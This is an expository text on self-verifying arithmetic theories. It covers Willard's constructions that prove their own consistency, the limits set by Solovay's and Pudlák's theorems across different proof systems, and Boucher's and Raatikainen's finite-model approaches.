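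ISREF(A) uses a schema because it needs a bounded formula that defines its set of axioms, and it is easy to check whether a sentence is an instance of the schema. Taking the Π1⁻ theorems of A themselves as axioms would be simpler, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem of PA.

The schema implies more than the theorems of A. If Φ is the sentence 0=1, the axiom implies that no number codes a proof of 0=1 in A. ISREF(PA) therefore proves Con(PA), which PA does not prove if PA is consistent. ISREF(PA) thus assumes the consistency of PA, and this affects how much its proof of its own consistency is worth.

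**The self-referring axioms.** Kleene's sentence concerns only proofs of 0=1, whereas ISREF(A) has an axiom about the provability of every sentence Ψ. To state these axioms, suppose that the quantifiers of Ψ stand at the front, as they do in some equivalent of any sentence. Write Ψ[i] for the sentence obtained from Ψ by letting every unbounded quantifier range only over the numbers from 0 to i. The axiom for Ψ is:

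for all x and y, if y codes a Hilbert-style proof of Ψ from ISREF(A), and no constant in that proof is larger than x−1, then Ψ[x−1].

Each of these infinitely many axioms refers to a theory that contains all of them. To write them, we extend the construction behind Kleene's sentence. We start with a template that has a blank in place of Ψ and a variable g. In the template, "proof from ISREF(A)" means a proof in which each axiom either belongs to the first three groups or is obtained from the template with code g by replacing the variable g with its value and filling in the blank. Let N be the code of our template. Once we substitute N for g, the template generates sentences that each refer to exactly the axioms in the first three groups and the sentences the template generates.

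The consistency proof requires the self-referring axioms to be Π1⁻ sentences, so the theory must be able to express proof checking with bounded quantifiers and functions that do not grow. Much of Willard's appendices is devoted to showing that it can. He encodes each symbol as six binary digits and treats the whole proof as one number. Since a constant is only part of the string, every constant in a proof is less than y−1, where y is the code of the proof.

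### The consistency proof

The proof assumes that A is *regularly consistent*, which means that a bounded formula of the right kind expresses "y codes a proof in A" and that every instance of the importing schema is true. If PA is consistent, every instance for PA is true, because PA refutes every false Π1⁻ sentence and would be inconsistent if it also proved one.

The finite model {0,…,i} contains only the numbers up to i, and the seven functions have their usual values in it. These values stay in the model because no function exceeds its largest input. For the same reason, a bounded formula about particular numbers up to i has the same truth value in the model as among the ordinary numbers. A Π1⁻ sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and mentions no constant above i is therefore also true in {0,…,i}, because any counterexample in the model would also be a counterexample among the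 ordinary numbers.

A sentence Ψ *fails at i* if ISREF(A) has a proof of Ψ with no constant greater than i, but Ψ[i] is false. The argument shows that no sentence fails at any number.

1. Suppose some sentence fails at some number. Let i be the least number at which this happens, let Ψ be a sentence that fails there, and let p be the code of the corresponding proof.
2. Ψ[i] is false, so Ψ is false in {0,…,i}.
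3. A proof that starts from sentences true in a model can lead only to sentences true in that model. So at least one axiom in the proof coded by p is false in {0,…,i}.
4. This axiom does not belong to the first three groups. Their axioms are Π1⁻ sentences, they are true of the ordinary numbers, and those in the proof have no constants above i. They are therefore true in {0,…,i}.
5. The false axiom is thus the self-referring axiom for some sentence Φ. Since it is false in {0,…,i}, there are numbers x and y up to i such that y codes a proof of Φ from ISREF(A), no constant in this proof is larger than x−1, and Φ[x−1] is false.
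6. These are bounded facts about numbers up to i, so they hold among the ordinary numbers too. Φ therefore fails at x−1. But x−1 is less than i, and i was the least number at which any sentence fails.

(Step 6 needs i to be greater than 0. If i were 0, then y in step 5 would have to be 0, which does not code a proof.)

So no sentence fails anywhere. This makes all the self-referring axioms true, because if the one for Ψ were false for some x and y, Ψ would fail at x−1. The other axioms are true by the assumption about A. Every axiom of ISREF(A) is therefore true of the ordinary numbers, so the theory has a model and is consistent.

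Step 6 of the argument uses the −1 in the self-referring axioms. If the axioms had Ψ[x] instead of Ψ[x−1], with the condition on constants changed to match, we would get a failure at x. Since x can be as large as i, this would not contradict the choice of i.

### What happens if every number has a successor

The model {0,…,i} has a greatest number, so the Successor Axiom is false in it, although the axiom is true of the ordinary numbers. If ISREF(A) had the Successor Axiom, the false axiom found in step 3 might be that one, and the proof would fail at step 4. No other proof would work either, because Solovay's theorem implies, as Willard points out, that the theory would be inconsistent even if we replaced its self-referring axioms with the single claim that no Hilbert-style proof leads from its axioms to 0=1.

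The Successor Axiom does not itself contradict the axioms of ISREF(A), which are all true of the ordinary numbers. If we add it to ISREF(A) and leave everything else unchanged, the resulting theory is true and consistent, but its self-referring axioms still concern only proofs from the original axioms. It therefore proves that ISREF(A) is consistent but does not prove its own consistency. The inconsistency arises only when we also change the self-referring axioms to cover the extended theory.

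ISREF(A) does not settle whether there is a greatest number. It cannot prove that there is one, since its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. It cannot prove the Successor Axiom either. A proof would use only finitely many axioms and constants, so we could choose a number i larger than all those constants. The axioms in the proof are true Π1⁻ sentences, so they would all hold in {0,…,i}, where the Successor Axiom is false. The set {0,…,i} is a model only of the axioms used in that proof, since ISREF(A) has constants for infinitely many different numbers and therefore has no finite model.

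Willard found that the method still works with an operation whose result can be somewhat larger than either input. His system ISTR(A) proves that any two numbers have a bitwise "or", the number with a binary 1 wherever either of the two has one. For example, the bitwise "or" of 5 (binary 101) and 2 (binary 010) is 7 (binary 111), which is larger than both. But the result never has more binary digits than the longer of the two numbers, so a range such as {0,…,7} or {0,…,15} is still closed under the operation. If a number represents a finite set, with a 1 for each member, bitwise "or" is the union of two sets. ISTR(A) can thus form unions, intersections and differences of finite sets without restriction, and it still proves a form of its own Hilbert-style consistency.

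### Tangibility reflection

The self-referring axioms are awkward to use directly because they mention the sizes of constants inside proofs, so Willard derives a simpler principle from them. A number x is *tangible* if there is a number v with x<v−1. Every number is tangible unless there is a greatest number, in which case only that number and the one just before it are not.

Let Ψ∀[x] be the sentence obtained from Ψ by limiting only its "for all" quantifiers to the numbers up to x, leaving "for some" unlimited. The *tangibility reflection principle* for Ψ is:

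if some number codes a proof of Ψ, then Ψ∀[x] holds for every tangible x.

ISREF(A) proves this for every Ψ. Suppose y codes a proof of Ψ from ISREF(A), and x is tangible, with x<v−1.

1. Let m be the larger of v and y. This number exists, since it is one of the two.
2. Every constant in the proof is less than y−1, so none is larger than m−1. (This is a Π1⁻ fact about the coding, which ISREF(A) imports from A.)
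3. The self-referring axiom for Ψ, with m in place of x, gives Ψ[m−1].
4. Ψ[m−1] implies Ψ∀[m−1]. The two sentences differ only in where the examples for "for some" may lie, and an example up to m−1 is still an example when the limit is gone.
5. Since x is less than m−1, Ψ∀[m−1] implies Ψ∀[x]. A claim about all numbers up to m−1 covers all numbers up to x.

Step 5 is the reason the principle leaves the "for some" quantifiers unlimited. Ψ[m−1] need not imply Ψ[x], because the required examples may be larger than x.

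The derivation also works if v is merely larger than x, because then x is at most v−1 and so at most m−1. ISREF(A) therefore proves slightly more than the principle requires, namely that if Ψ is provable, Ψ∀[x] holds for every x except possibly the greatest number.

The strength of the principle depends on the form of Ψ. If Ψ is the Π1⁻ sentence "for all u, P(u)", a proof of Ψ guarantees P(u) for every u up to any tangible x. If Ψ is "for every u there is a w such that P(u, w)", a proof guarantees that each u up to x has such a w, but w may be larger than x. A Σ1⁻ sentence "for some w, P(w)" has no unbounded "for all" quantifier, so Ψ∀[x] is the same as Ψ. Since 0 is tangible (take v=2), ISREF(A) proves the full reflection principle, "if Ψ is provable, then Ψ", for every Σ1⁻ sentence Ψ.

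Consistency is the special case in which Ψ is 0=1. This sentence has no quantifiers, so if some number codes a proof of 0=1 from ISREF(A), then 0=1. Since 1≠0 is an axiom, ISREF(A) proves its own consistency sentence, which states that no number codes such a proof.

Löb's theorem prevents PA from having full reflection for Σ1⁻ sentences. It does not apply to ISREF(A), because derivability condition D2 or D3 fails there, so ISREF(A) can have this reflection even for false Σ1⁻ sentences that it does not prove.

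Tangibility reflection also differs from earlier partial consistency proofs, in which a theory proves that no number in some definable cut codes a proof of 0=1. It applies to proofs with any code y and limits only the range over which the proved sentence must hold. The tangible numbers also do not form a definable cut in ISREF(A), because ISREF(A) cannot prove that every tangible number has a tangible successor.

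Willard mentions a version with parameters, for formulas with a free variable. A slightly modified theory proves that for every number n, if Ψ(n) is provable, then Ψ(n)∀[x] holds for every tangible x. According to Willard, the consistency proof is much the same. Tangibility is stricter for ISTR(A), where a number x is tangible only if it is smaller than v/2 for some v. If there is a greatest number, this excludes roughly the upper half of the numbers.

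### Full reflection for Π1⁻ sentences is still impossible

One might hope to remove the restriction to tangible numbers by finding a better theory or by giving up still more arithmetic. Willard's Theorem 7.2 rules this out. It applies to any consistent theory α, whether or not α proves that successors, sums or products exist, under three conditions:

- α proves every Π1⁻ theorem of PA;
- a bounded formula in the functions that do not grow expresses "y codes a proof of s";
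- the method of proof is sound and complete for α, which means that it proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model of α.

The theorem states that, for at least one Π1⁻ sentence Υ, α does not prove "if □Υ, then Υ", where □Υ means "some number codes a proof of Υ from α". The proof needs only a Π1⁻ form of Gödel's sentence G.

1. α proves G ↔ ¬□G, since it has the Π1⁻ theorems of PA.
2. Suppose α proves □G → G. By line 1, α also proves ¬□G → G. One of □G and ¬□G must hold, so α proves G.
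3. Some particular number codes this proof of G. α can verify this, so it proves □G.
4. By line 1, α then proves ¬G as well, and is inconsistent.

This argument uses only one of the derivability conditions, D1 (in line 3), which holds even where large numbers are lacking. So full reflection for Π1⁻ sentences remains impossible, even though consistency and full reflection for Σ1⁻ sentences are possible. The result also covers proof methods that lack modus ponens, because the third condition guarantees that α can still prove the conclusions in lines 2 and 4, perhaps by a much longer proof.

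From its self-referring axioms, ISREF(A) proves that if y codes a proof of Ψ, then Ψ∀[y−1]. Willard remarks that essentially no consistent theory can prove this for every Ψ with y in place of y−1. Gödel's sentence G shows why. G∀[y] means that no number up to y codes a proof of G. If α proved that G∀[y] holds whenever y codes a proof of G, it would prove that no y codes such a proof, because G∀[y] rules out y itself. It would therefore prove G, and by lines 3 and 4 it would be inconsistent. With y−1 there is no contradiction, because G∀[y−1] rules out only numbers below y.

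Like other self-verifying theories of this kind, ISREF(A) has a model in which G is false and some number p codes a proof of G. The slightly stronger form of tangibility reflection implies that G holds up to every number except possibly the greatest. If p were not the greatest number, G would hold up to p, and p would not code a proof of G. So p is the greatest number in the model, and the longer proofs that D2 and D3 require have no codes in it.

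### The objection to declared consistency

ISREF(A) proves its own consistency from axioms that we added for that purpose. The derivation through tangibility reflection does not change this, because its premises already assert that whatever ISREF(A) proves is true up to a certain size. Willard anticipates this objection when he presents a companion system that has its own consistency as an axiom. He supposes that readers will ask how such a system can be nontrivial.

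He replies that most theories become inconsistent when they gain such an axiom, as PA does with Kleene's sentence. On this view, the achievement is the theorem that ISREF(A) is consistent whenever A is regularly consistent. Willard makes the same point about a later system, where proving that it preserves consistency was harder than defining it or encoding its self-reference.

This answers the charge of triviality, but it does not make the axioms evidence of consistency. Elsewhere Willard describes such axioms as giving a theory "an almost instinctive form of faith" in its own consistency, and he concedes that this is less than a full-scale proof. He argues for accepting the compromise because the axiom covers all proofs, while a consistency statement restricted to a definable cut covers only those whose codes lie in the cut.

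How much confidence the consistency proof provides depends on what one already believes about A. When A=PA, ISREF(PA) is consistent if and only if PA is. The finite-model argument shows that if PA is consistent, so is ISREF(PA). Conversely, if PA proved 0=1, ISREF(PA) would import 0=1 through its schema and be inconsistent too. Someone who accepts that PA is consistent, as most mathematicians do, therefore has equally good reason to accept ISREF(PA) and to regard its consistency sentence as true, but the proof offers no reassurance to someone who doubts PA.

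The finite-model argument uses only finite models and the principle that a nonempty collection of numbers has a least member, so PA can prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of ISREF(PA). But PA cannot prove that ISREF(PA) is consistent, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). ISREF(PA) proves both consistency statements because its axioms already include what is required for each.

A sceptic about PA might choose a weaker theory for A. The finite-model argument requires only that the instances of the importing schema be true, which is easier to believe when A is weaker, though a weaker A also means fewer imported theorems. The sceptic would still have to accept the argument itself, including the step that picks the least i at which a sentence fails. That step uses induction over all numbers, which ISREF(A) does not provide.

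The consistency sentence gives someone who reasons only inside ISREF(PA) no independent check, since PA plus Kleene's sentence also proves its own consistency, even though it is inconsistent. ISREF(PA) differs in having a finite-model proof, which is not among its axioms. Someone who accepts that proof on other grounds can use ISREF(PA) knowing that its consistency sentence is true, provided that PA is consistent.

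## Willard's second construction: keeping addition by restricting the form of proofs

ISREF(A) leaves open whether every number has a successor. IS(A), the first theory Willard published, proves that every two numbers have a sum, so it also proves that every number has a successor. By Solovay's theorem, it cannot then prove that no Hilbert-style proof leads from its axioms to 0=1. Instead, it proves that no *tableau proof* leads from its axioms to 0=1. Tableau proofs yield the same theorems as Hilbert-style proofs but can be far longer, and the consistency of IS(A) depends on this difference in length.

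### Tableau proofs

A tableau proof starts from the negation of the sentence to be proved and takes it and the axioms apart until every possibility ends in a contradiction. Consider the claim that 2 and 2 have a sum, which the language of IS(A) expresses as "for some z, z−2=2". Its tableau proof is a column of six sentences:

1. For every z, z−2≠2. (This is the negation of the claim.)
2. For every x and every y there is a z with z−x=y. (This is the axiom that addition is total.)
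3. For every y there is a z with z−2=y. (Line 2, with 2 for x.)
4. There is a z with z−2=2. (Line 3, with 2 for y.)
5. u−2=2. (Here u is a new name for the z of line 4.)
6. u−2≠2. (Line 1, with u for z.)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, which completes the proof. A *parameter* is a name, like u, introduced for a number that exists according to an earlier line.

Most proofs also branch. A line "B or C" splits the column in two, with one part starting with B and the other with C. Likewise, "if B then C" splits it into ¬B and C. The resulting tree counts as a proof if every branch, followed from the root down, contains some sentence and its negation.

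Tableau rules break sentences into parts, and none of them combines two theorems. Suppose we have proved A and "if A then B". A Hilbert-style proof can add B as its next line. A tableau proof of B starts from ¬B and can bring in only axioms. If A and "if A then B" are axioms, the second splits into ¬A and B, and both branches close. If they are theorems but not axioms, neither can be used as a premise, and we have to prove B from the axioms from scratch. Gerhard Gentzen's cut elimination theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, but Willard notes that it may be more than exponentially longer than the proofs it replaces.

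Willard gives an example of how much lemmas can shorten a proof. Lemma 0 states that every number v has a double, 2v. Applying Lemma 0 twice proves Lemma 1, that 4v exists for every v. Applying Lemma 1 twice proves Lemma 2, that 16v exists, and in general Lemma i states that 2^(2^i)·v exists. Each lemma follows from the previous one in a few lines. Lemma 10, applied to v=1, shows that 2¹⁰²⁴ exists, a number with 309 decimal digits. A tableau proof cannot prove Lemma 10 and then use it, so it must either start from 1 and double 1,024 times or write out 2¹⁰²⁴ as a constant with over a thousand binary digits.

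### IS(A) and its consistency proof

IS(A) has the same constants, basic axioms and importing schema as ISREF(A), so it proves every Π1⁻ theorem of A. It adds the axiom that addition is total. It has only one self-referring axiom, whereas ISREF(A) has infinitely many. This axiom, a variant of Kleene's sentence, states that no number codes a tableau proof of 0=1 from IS(A). Every axiom of IS(A) except the totality of addition is a Π1⁻ sentence.

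The finite models {0,…,i} cannot be used here, because the addition axiom is false in all of them. The proof shows that any tableau proof of 0=1 would have to mention a smaller number that also codes such a proof. The argument again assumes that A is regularly consistent, so every axiom of IS(A), except perhaps the self-referring one, is true of the ordinary numbers. Suppose IS(A) is inconsistent, and let y be the least code of a tableau proof of 0=1.

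1. The root of the tree is 0≠1, which is true. We follow one branch down from the root and give each parameter a value as we meet it. Where the tree splits, we take a side that is true under these values.
2. If the addition axiom introduces a parameter as the sum of two terms, we give it that sum as its value. Every other "for some" in the proof is bounded, so we can choose a value within the bound.
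3. Since y codes a proof, the branch contains a sentence and its negation, and one of the two is false. The rules lead from true sentences to true sentences, so the falsehood comes from the one axiom that may be false, the self-referring axiom.
4. That axiom has the form "for every p, p does not code a tableau proof of 0=1". It enters the contradiction through its instances, in which a term takes the place of p, because the two contradictory sentences on a branch are always bounded. One of these instances is therefore false, and the value of its term is a number p that does code a tableau proof of 0=1.
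5. Every value on the branch is less than y, so p is less than y. But y was the least such code.

Step 5 follows from counting the bits in the proof. The number y has about log₂ y binary digits, so the proof it codes is about log₂ y bits long. The values on the branch start from the constants in the axioms. An axiom that contains a large constant is at least about twice as long as the constant itself, as 2n−n=n is, so the constant's value stays below √y. Since the basic functions never exceed their largest input, only the addition axiom leads to larger values. Each use of it at most doubles the largest value so far and adds a sentence of more than six bits to the proof. The proof has room for at most (log₂ y)/6 such sentences, so the doublings multiply a value by at most y^(1/6). All values therefore stay below y^(1/2) × y^(1/6) = y^(2/3), which is less than y.

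For instance, a proof of 600 bits has a code of about 2⁶⁰⁰. The proof's constants are below 2³⁰⁰, and it can contain at most 100 doublings, so no value on the branch reaches 2⁴⁰⁰.

The count fails if multiplication is total. Ten doublings turn 2 into 2,048, but ten squarings turn it into 2¹⁰²⁴. Even if each squaring took sixty bits instead of six, a proof of 600 bits could hold ten of them and reach a number far larger than its own code. Then p in step 4 could be larger than y, and there would be no contradiction.

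In his 2011 paper, Willard states the principle behind the count in general form. He starts with a theory whose base axioms are true Π1 sentences and adds Π1 sentences that may be false but have no counterexample below 2^J. He calls the theory *tight* if every proof of 0=1 from such axioms has a code of at least J+2 binary digits. Suppose the added sentence declares the enlarged theory consistent and is false. If the smallest code of a proof of 0=1 has L digits, the sentence has no counterexample below 2^(L−1). Tightness then requires L to be at least L+1, which is impossible. So a tight theory can declare its own consistency and remain consistent.

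### ISλ(A): reflection for tableau proofs

The self-referring axiom of IS(A) concerns only proofs of 0=1. Willard also defines a stronger theory, ISλ(A), with an axiom for every sentence Ψ. Here λ is a fixed number between 0.01 and 1, and the axiom for Ψ is:

for all x, y and z, if y codes a tableau proof of Ψ from ISλ(A), and y^λ < z/x, then Ψ holds with its "for all" quantifiers limited to numbers up to x and its "for some" quantifiers limited to numbers up to z.

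Willard proves that ISλ(A) is consistent when λ=3/4 and A is regularly consistent. The proof extends the one for IS(A), using the least z for which an axiom fails in place of the least y. He writes that he is convinced the same result holds for every λ above 0.01, but he does not prove it for other values.

These axioms yield a form of tangibility reflection. A number x is *tangible* if x^k is less than some number v, where k is a fixed whole number greater than 1/(1−λ). For λ=3/4, k can be any whole number from 5 upwards. ISλ(A) proves that if Ψ has a tableau proof, then Ψ∀[x] holds for every tangible x. (As before, Ψ∀[x] limits only the "for all" quantifiers.) To derive this for a proof with code y and a positive x, let z be the larger of v and y. We need y^λ·x < z.

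- If x^k < y, then y^λ·x is less than y^(λ+1/k), which is less than y because 1/k is less than 1−λ.
- If x^k ≥ y, then y^λ·x is at most x^(kλ+1), which is at most x^k because kλ+1 is less than k, and x^k is less than v.

The axiom for Ψ then applies. As with ISREF(A), the theory's own consistency follows, and so does full reflection for Σ1⁻ sentences.

The tangible numbers now form a definable cut. If x is positive and x^k < v, then (x+1)^k is at most 2^k·x^k, which is less than 2^k·v, and doubling v k times gives 2^k·v. ISλ(A) cannot prove that the cut contains every number. If it proved that multiplication is total, it could also prove this, since x^k would always exist and so would a larger number. It would then have full reflection for Π1⁻ sentences, which no consistent theory of this kind can have. Willard concludes that the version of ISλ(PA) with total multiplication is inconsistent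 for every value of λ.

A theory can keep multiplication total if the axioms about its own proofs are weakened. Willard describes a theory ISM(A) whose axioms apply only when y·log₂(x+2) < log₂ z, and he reports that a routine adaptation of the same proof shows it is consistent. When x=0 and Ψ is 0=1, its axiom implies that y does not code a tableau proof of 0=1, provided that some number is larger than 2^y. ISM(A) does not prove that exponentiation is total, so it cannot remove this condition, and it does not prove its own consistency.

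### Total multiplication and Herbrand proofs

The failure of the count shows only that one consistency proof for IS(A) does not carry over to multiplication. In a conference paper of 2000, Willard proved that if A extends PA, the version of IS(A) with total multiplication is inconsistent. He again explains this informally by comparing doublings with squarings. After n squarings we reach a number with about 2^n binary digits, although the proof that it exists has only about n steps. A short proof can therefore show that codes much longer than itself exist, and Gödel's argument depends on such codes. After n doublings the number has only about n digits, so it is shorter than the proof that it exists.

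Other theories with total multiplication have the same limit. According to the survey in Willard's 2011 paper, Zofia Adamowicz and P. Zbierski showed that IΔ₀ with Ω₁ cannot prove its own consistency even for *Herbrand proofs*, which, like tableau proofs, do not reuse lemmas. Prompted by their work, Willard proved in 2002 and 2007 that IΔ₀ without Ω₁, and most other theories that prove multiplication is total, cannot prove their own tableau consistency.

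The obstacle seems to be the growth of the results rather than multiplication itself. Willard reports that self-verifying tableau theories can recognise that multiplication with rounding is total, where this operation is like computer floating-point multiplication but has no upper limit. They can also have two total functions that give the left and right halves of the digits of a product. Neither function produces a result with twice as many digits as its inputs, so repeated use does not produce numbers like 2^(2^n).

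Herbrand proofs differ from tableau proofs in how they treat "for some". A tableau proof introduces a parameter when it needs one. A Herbrand proof first rewrites the axioms, replacing the "there is a y" in a statement such as "for every x there is a y" with a new function symbol that gives a suitable y for each x. It then derives a contradiction from finitely many quantifier-free instances. Leszek Kołodziejczyk pointed out to Willard in 2005 that in extreme cases a Herbrand proof can be exponentially longer than a tableau proof of the same theorem.

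If Herbrand proofs are that much longer, a theory may be able to rule out a Herbrand proof of 0=1 even though it cannot rule out a tableau proof. In 2009 Willard found unusual axiomatisations of IΔ₀ that prove their own Herbrand consistency and the totality of multiplication, but cannot prove their own tableau consistency. The totality of multiplication has to be a theorem of these theories, not an axiom. Since a Herbrand proof can start only from axioms, it must derive this theorem again wherever it needs it, and the extra length offsets the faster growth. The result does not conflict with that of Adamowicz and Zbierski, whose theory also has Ω₁. It means that whether a theory can prove its own consistency may depend on which of its theorems we choose as axioms.

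### How many lemmas can come back

Tableau proofs exclude all lemmas, but the consistency argument tolerates some. Willard defines a *Tab-k proof* as a list of tableau proofs in which each may use the conclusions of the earlier ones as axioms, provided that those conclusions are Πk or Σk sentences. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that P", and a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for all y, P", with P bounded in both cases. (In these later papers the language has function symbols for addition and doubling, but still none for multiplication.)

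In 2005 Willard constructed a theory that recognises addition as total and proves the Π1 theorems of a given true theory such as PA. The theory proves its own consistency in the sense that no two Tab-1 proofs lead from its axioms to a Π1 sentence and its negation. He had shown in 2004 that theories with total addition cannot verify their own consistency for Tab-2 proofs. The difference is that a Tab-2 proof can use the doubling lemmas, because "for every v, 2^(2^i)·v exists" is a Π2 sentence. It can go through them one by one and reach 2^(2^n) in about n steps using only addition, so it gets the growth of repeated squaring without any axiom about multiplication. A Σ1 lemma can pass on one particular number to later proofs, but it gives them no general method for producing larger ones.

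Lemmas can also return in a less obvious way. The law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", is a theorem of classical logic, and each instance of it has a short tableau proof. Adopting all its instances as axioms therefore adds no theorems. Yet Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that this change destroys self-verification. Suppose we have tableau proofs of φ and of "if φ then ψ". We can then prove ψ as follows:

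1. Start from ¬ψ.
2. Add the axiom "φ or not φ", and split the tree.
3. Under ¬φ, attach the proof of φ. It too starts from ¬φ, so all its branches close.
4. Under φ, attach the proof of "if φ then ψ". Its starting point, the negation of that sentence, amounts to φ together with ¬ψ, and both are already on the branch.

The new proof is only slightly longer than the two old ones together, as it would be with modus ponens. The arguments of Pudlák and Solovay then apply to these extended tableau proofs. They show that a consistent theory that proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication, and proves that successor is total, cannot prove its own consistency with respect to such proofs. Willard only summarises the proof of this result.

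Whether a self-verifying theory with total addition can treat excluded middle as an axiom depends on the formulas to which the axiom applies. Willard says it can for bounded formulas, though he does not give a detailed proof, and he conjectures that it can for Π1 sentences. It cannot for Π2 sentences.

### The possible and impossible combinations

The table below shows whether a theory can be self-verifying, depending on which functions it recognises as total and which kind of proof its consistency sentence covers. "Possible" means that at least one such self-verifying theory exists. "Impossible" means that no such theory can be self-verifying if it also proves the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. For tableau proofs with total multiplication, Willard claims this only for most such theories. "Unsettled" means that his papers contain neither a construction nor a proof that none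 exists.

| Kind of proof | Successor not total | Successor total | Addition total | Multiplication total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert-style | Possible: ISREF(A) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Tableau, with excluded middle as an axiom for all sentences | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Tableau, with Π2 and Σ2 lemmas (Tab-2) | Possible | Unsettled | Impossible | Impossible |
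| Tableau, with excluded middle as an axiom for Π1 sentences | Possible | Unsettled | Unsettled; conjectured possible | Impossible |
| Tableau, with Π1 and Σ1 lemmas (Tab-1) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Tableau | Possible | Possible | Possible: IS(A), ISλ(A) | Impossible |
| Herbrand | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible for unusual axiomatisations of IΔ₀; impossible for IΔ₀ with Ω₁ |

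All the entries under "Successor not total" follow from the finite-model argument for ISREF(A). That argument requires only that anything proved from sentences true in a model is also true in that model, which holds for every kind of proof in the table.

### Whether tableau consistency is consistency

Tableau proofs and Hilbert-style proofs yield the same theorems, so a theory with no tableau proof of 0=1 has no Hilbert-style proof of it either. But IS(A) cannot prove this implication. If it could, it would prove its own Hilbert-style consistency, which Solovay's theorem rules out. IS(A) therefore has a model in which some number codes a Hilbert-style proof of 0=1 but no number codes a tableau proof of it. The tableau proof that cut elimination would produce is too long to have a code in that model.

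The same gap affects theorems that have tableau proofs. Suppose one number codes a tableau proof of Φ and another codes a tableau proof of ¬Φ, so that the theory is inconsistent in the usual sense. The self-referring axiom of IS(A) does not directly exclude this case, because it concerns only proofs of 0=1, and a tableau proof of 0=1 built from the other two might again be too long to have a code. Similarly, if Φ and "if Φ then Ψ" both have tableau proofs, it does not follow within IS(A) that Ψ has one. The consistency sentence alone therefore gives little assurance that the theorems of IS(A) can safely be combined.

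ISλ(A) closes part of the gap. If two Σ1⁻ sentences have tableau proofs, ISλ(A) can prove by reflection that both are true, and hence that their conjunction is true, without a joint proof. For a Π1⁻ sentence Φ, reflection guarantees only that Φ has no tangible counterexample. If Φ and ¬Φ both had tableau proofs, it would follow that Φ has a counterexample that is not tangible, which is not a contradiction.

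Willard's 2005 theory better deserves to be called "consistent", because its axiom directly rules out Tab-1 proofs of both a Π1 sentence and its negation. Willard points out that this has a practical use, since once such a theory has proved a Π1 or Σ1 sentence, it can also conclude that searching for a proof of the negation is pointless. Tab-1 proofs may also reuse Π1 and Σ1 lemmas freely. The assurance does not cover proofs that reuse lemmas of the form "for every x there is a y", which ordinary mathematics uses constantly. Even Lemma 1 of the doubling example, that 4v exists for every v, has this form.

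## Theories that derive their consistency from finite models

Boucher's theory F and a set theory of Pakhomov's prove their own consistency without an axiom that asserts it, whereas Willard's theories rely on such axioms. Each proves that a proof of a contradiction cannot exist, because every line of such a proof would have to be true in a certain finite model. The method requires every finite set of the theory's axioms to have a finite model, so it cannot apply to a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, whose seven axioms have only infinite models.

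### Two forerunners

Jeroslow's *Consistency statements in formal theories* (1971) gave an early example of a theory that proves its own consistency and allows a finite universe. Boucher's *Consistency* (2006), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, describes this theory as a fixed-point extension of the axiom "either Q holds, or all things are equal". A fixed point is a sentence obtained from the diagonal lemma, so Jeroslow's theory, like Willard's theories, still has an axiom that refers to itself.

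The words "or all things are equal" are what let the theory escape Pudlák's theorem. If its consistency sentence has the ordinary form, the theory cannot prove Q. It must then have a model in which Q fails, and by its own axiom such a model has only one element. (In that model 0 and 1 are the same thing, so 0=1 is true there. Theories with function symbols and a one-element model have to express consistency with a different absurdity, such as 0≠0.)

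Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent axiomatisable theory containing Q can define arithmetical truth. In *The Concept of Truth in a Finite Universe*, Panu Raatikainen (2000) asked what happens if the universe may be finite, and devised a theory called Truncated Arithmetic to find out. Its ten axioms arrange the numbers in a line starting from 0 and give the usual rules for successor, addition and multiplication, but they allow a last number, which is its own successor. Any result that would exceed the last number becomes the last number. In the model {0,…,5}, for instance, 2×2 is still 4, but 3+4 is 5. The theory has a model of every finite size, and the ordinary numbers are also a model.

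If an equation between polynomials has a solution in the ordinary numbers, Truncated Arithmetic proves that it has one. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that any fact a mechanical search can confirm is equivalent to the solvability of some such equation. A machine can check whether a sentence is true in a given finite model, so there is a formula Sat(m, s) such that Truncated Arithmetic proves Sat(m, s) exactly when the finite model with code m satisfies the sentence with code s. Since the one-element model satisfies the ten axioms, Truncated Arithmetic proves that some model satisfies them, and so in a sense proves its own consistency.

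Raatikainen advises taking this "with a grain of salt", because the theory cannot prove many basic facts about Sat. It has a one-element model, in which every equation is true because both sides name the same element. Sat states that an equation has a solution, so Sat(m, s) holds there for all m and s, even when s is the code of 0≠0. Thus, although Truncated Arithmetic proves that its axioms have a model, it cannot prove that 0≠0 has none, which it would need to conclude that its axioms are consistent.

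### Boucher's arithmetic without the Successor Axiom

Boucher (2006), in *Arithmetic Without the Successor Axiom*, treats Raatikainen's theory as a weaker, first-order variant of F, which is strong enough to complete the argument. F uses second-order logic, which has variables for properties and relations as well as for things. Its language can express that n is a number, that m is the successor of n, and that n is the size of the property P, meaning that exactly n things have P. The axioms are:

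- F1: a property has at most one size.
- F2: the size of P is 0 exactly when nothing has P.
- F3: suppose that m is the successor of the number n, that a does not have P, and that Q belongs to a, to the things that have P, and to nothing else. Then n is the size of P exactly when m is the size of Q.
- F4: induction holds for every formula.

In addition, every formula that does not itself quantify over properties defines a property.

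Boucher proves that F is equivalent to second-order Peano arithmetic without the Successor Axiom. He had already posted a theory in this simpler form in *Is Con_Q provable in Q?* (2005). Its axioms are that no number has two successors, that different numbers never share a successor, that 0 is not a successor, and that induction holds. This version does not need size as a primitive notion, but it keeps the variables for properties and relations and uses them to define addition and multiplication.

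The ordinary numbers are a model of F, and so is each initial segment {0,…,n}, including {0} alone. A model that contains a number also contains all smaller numbers, but it need not contain any larger ones. F therefore neither proves nor refutes that there is a greatest number. Boucher defends leaving this open. He argues that we can support the Successor Axiom only by imagining that we add one forever, and that we may not be able to distinguish this in our imagination from adding one to a very large number. He also thinks that Edward Nelson, who doubted that the infinite series of numbers exists, should have given up the Successor Axiom instead of restricting induction, because the Successor Axiom, unlike induction, implies that there are many numbers. Even without the Successor Axiom, F proves substantial theorems of number theory, up to Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity.

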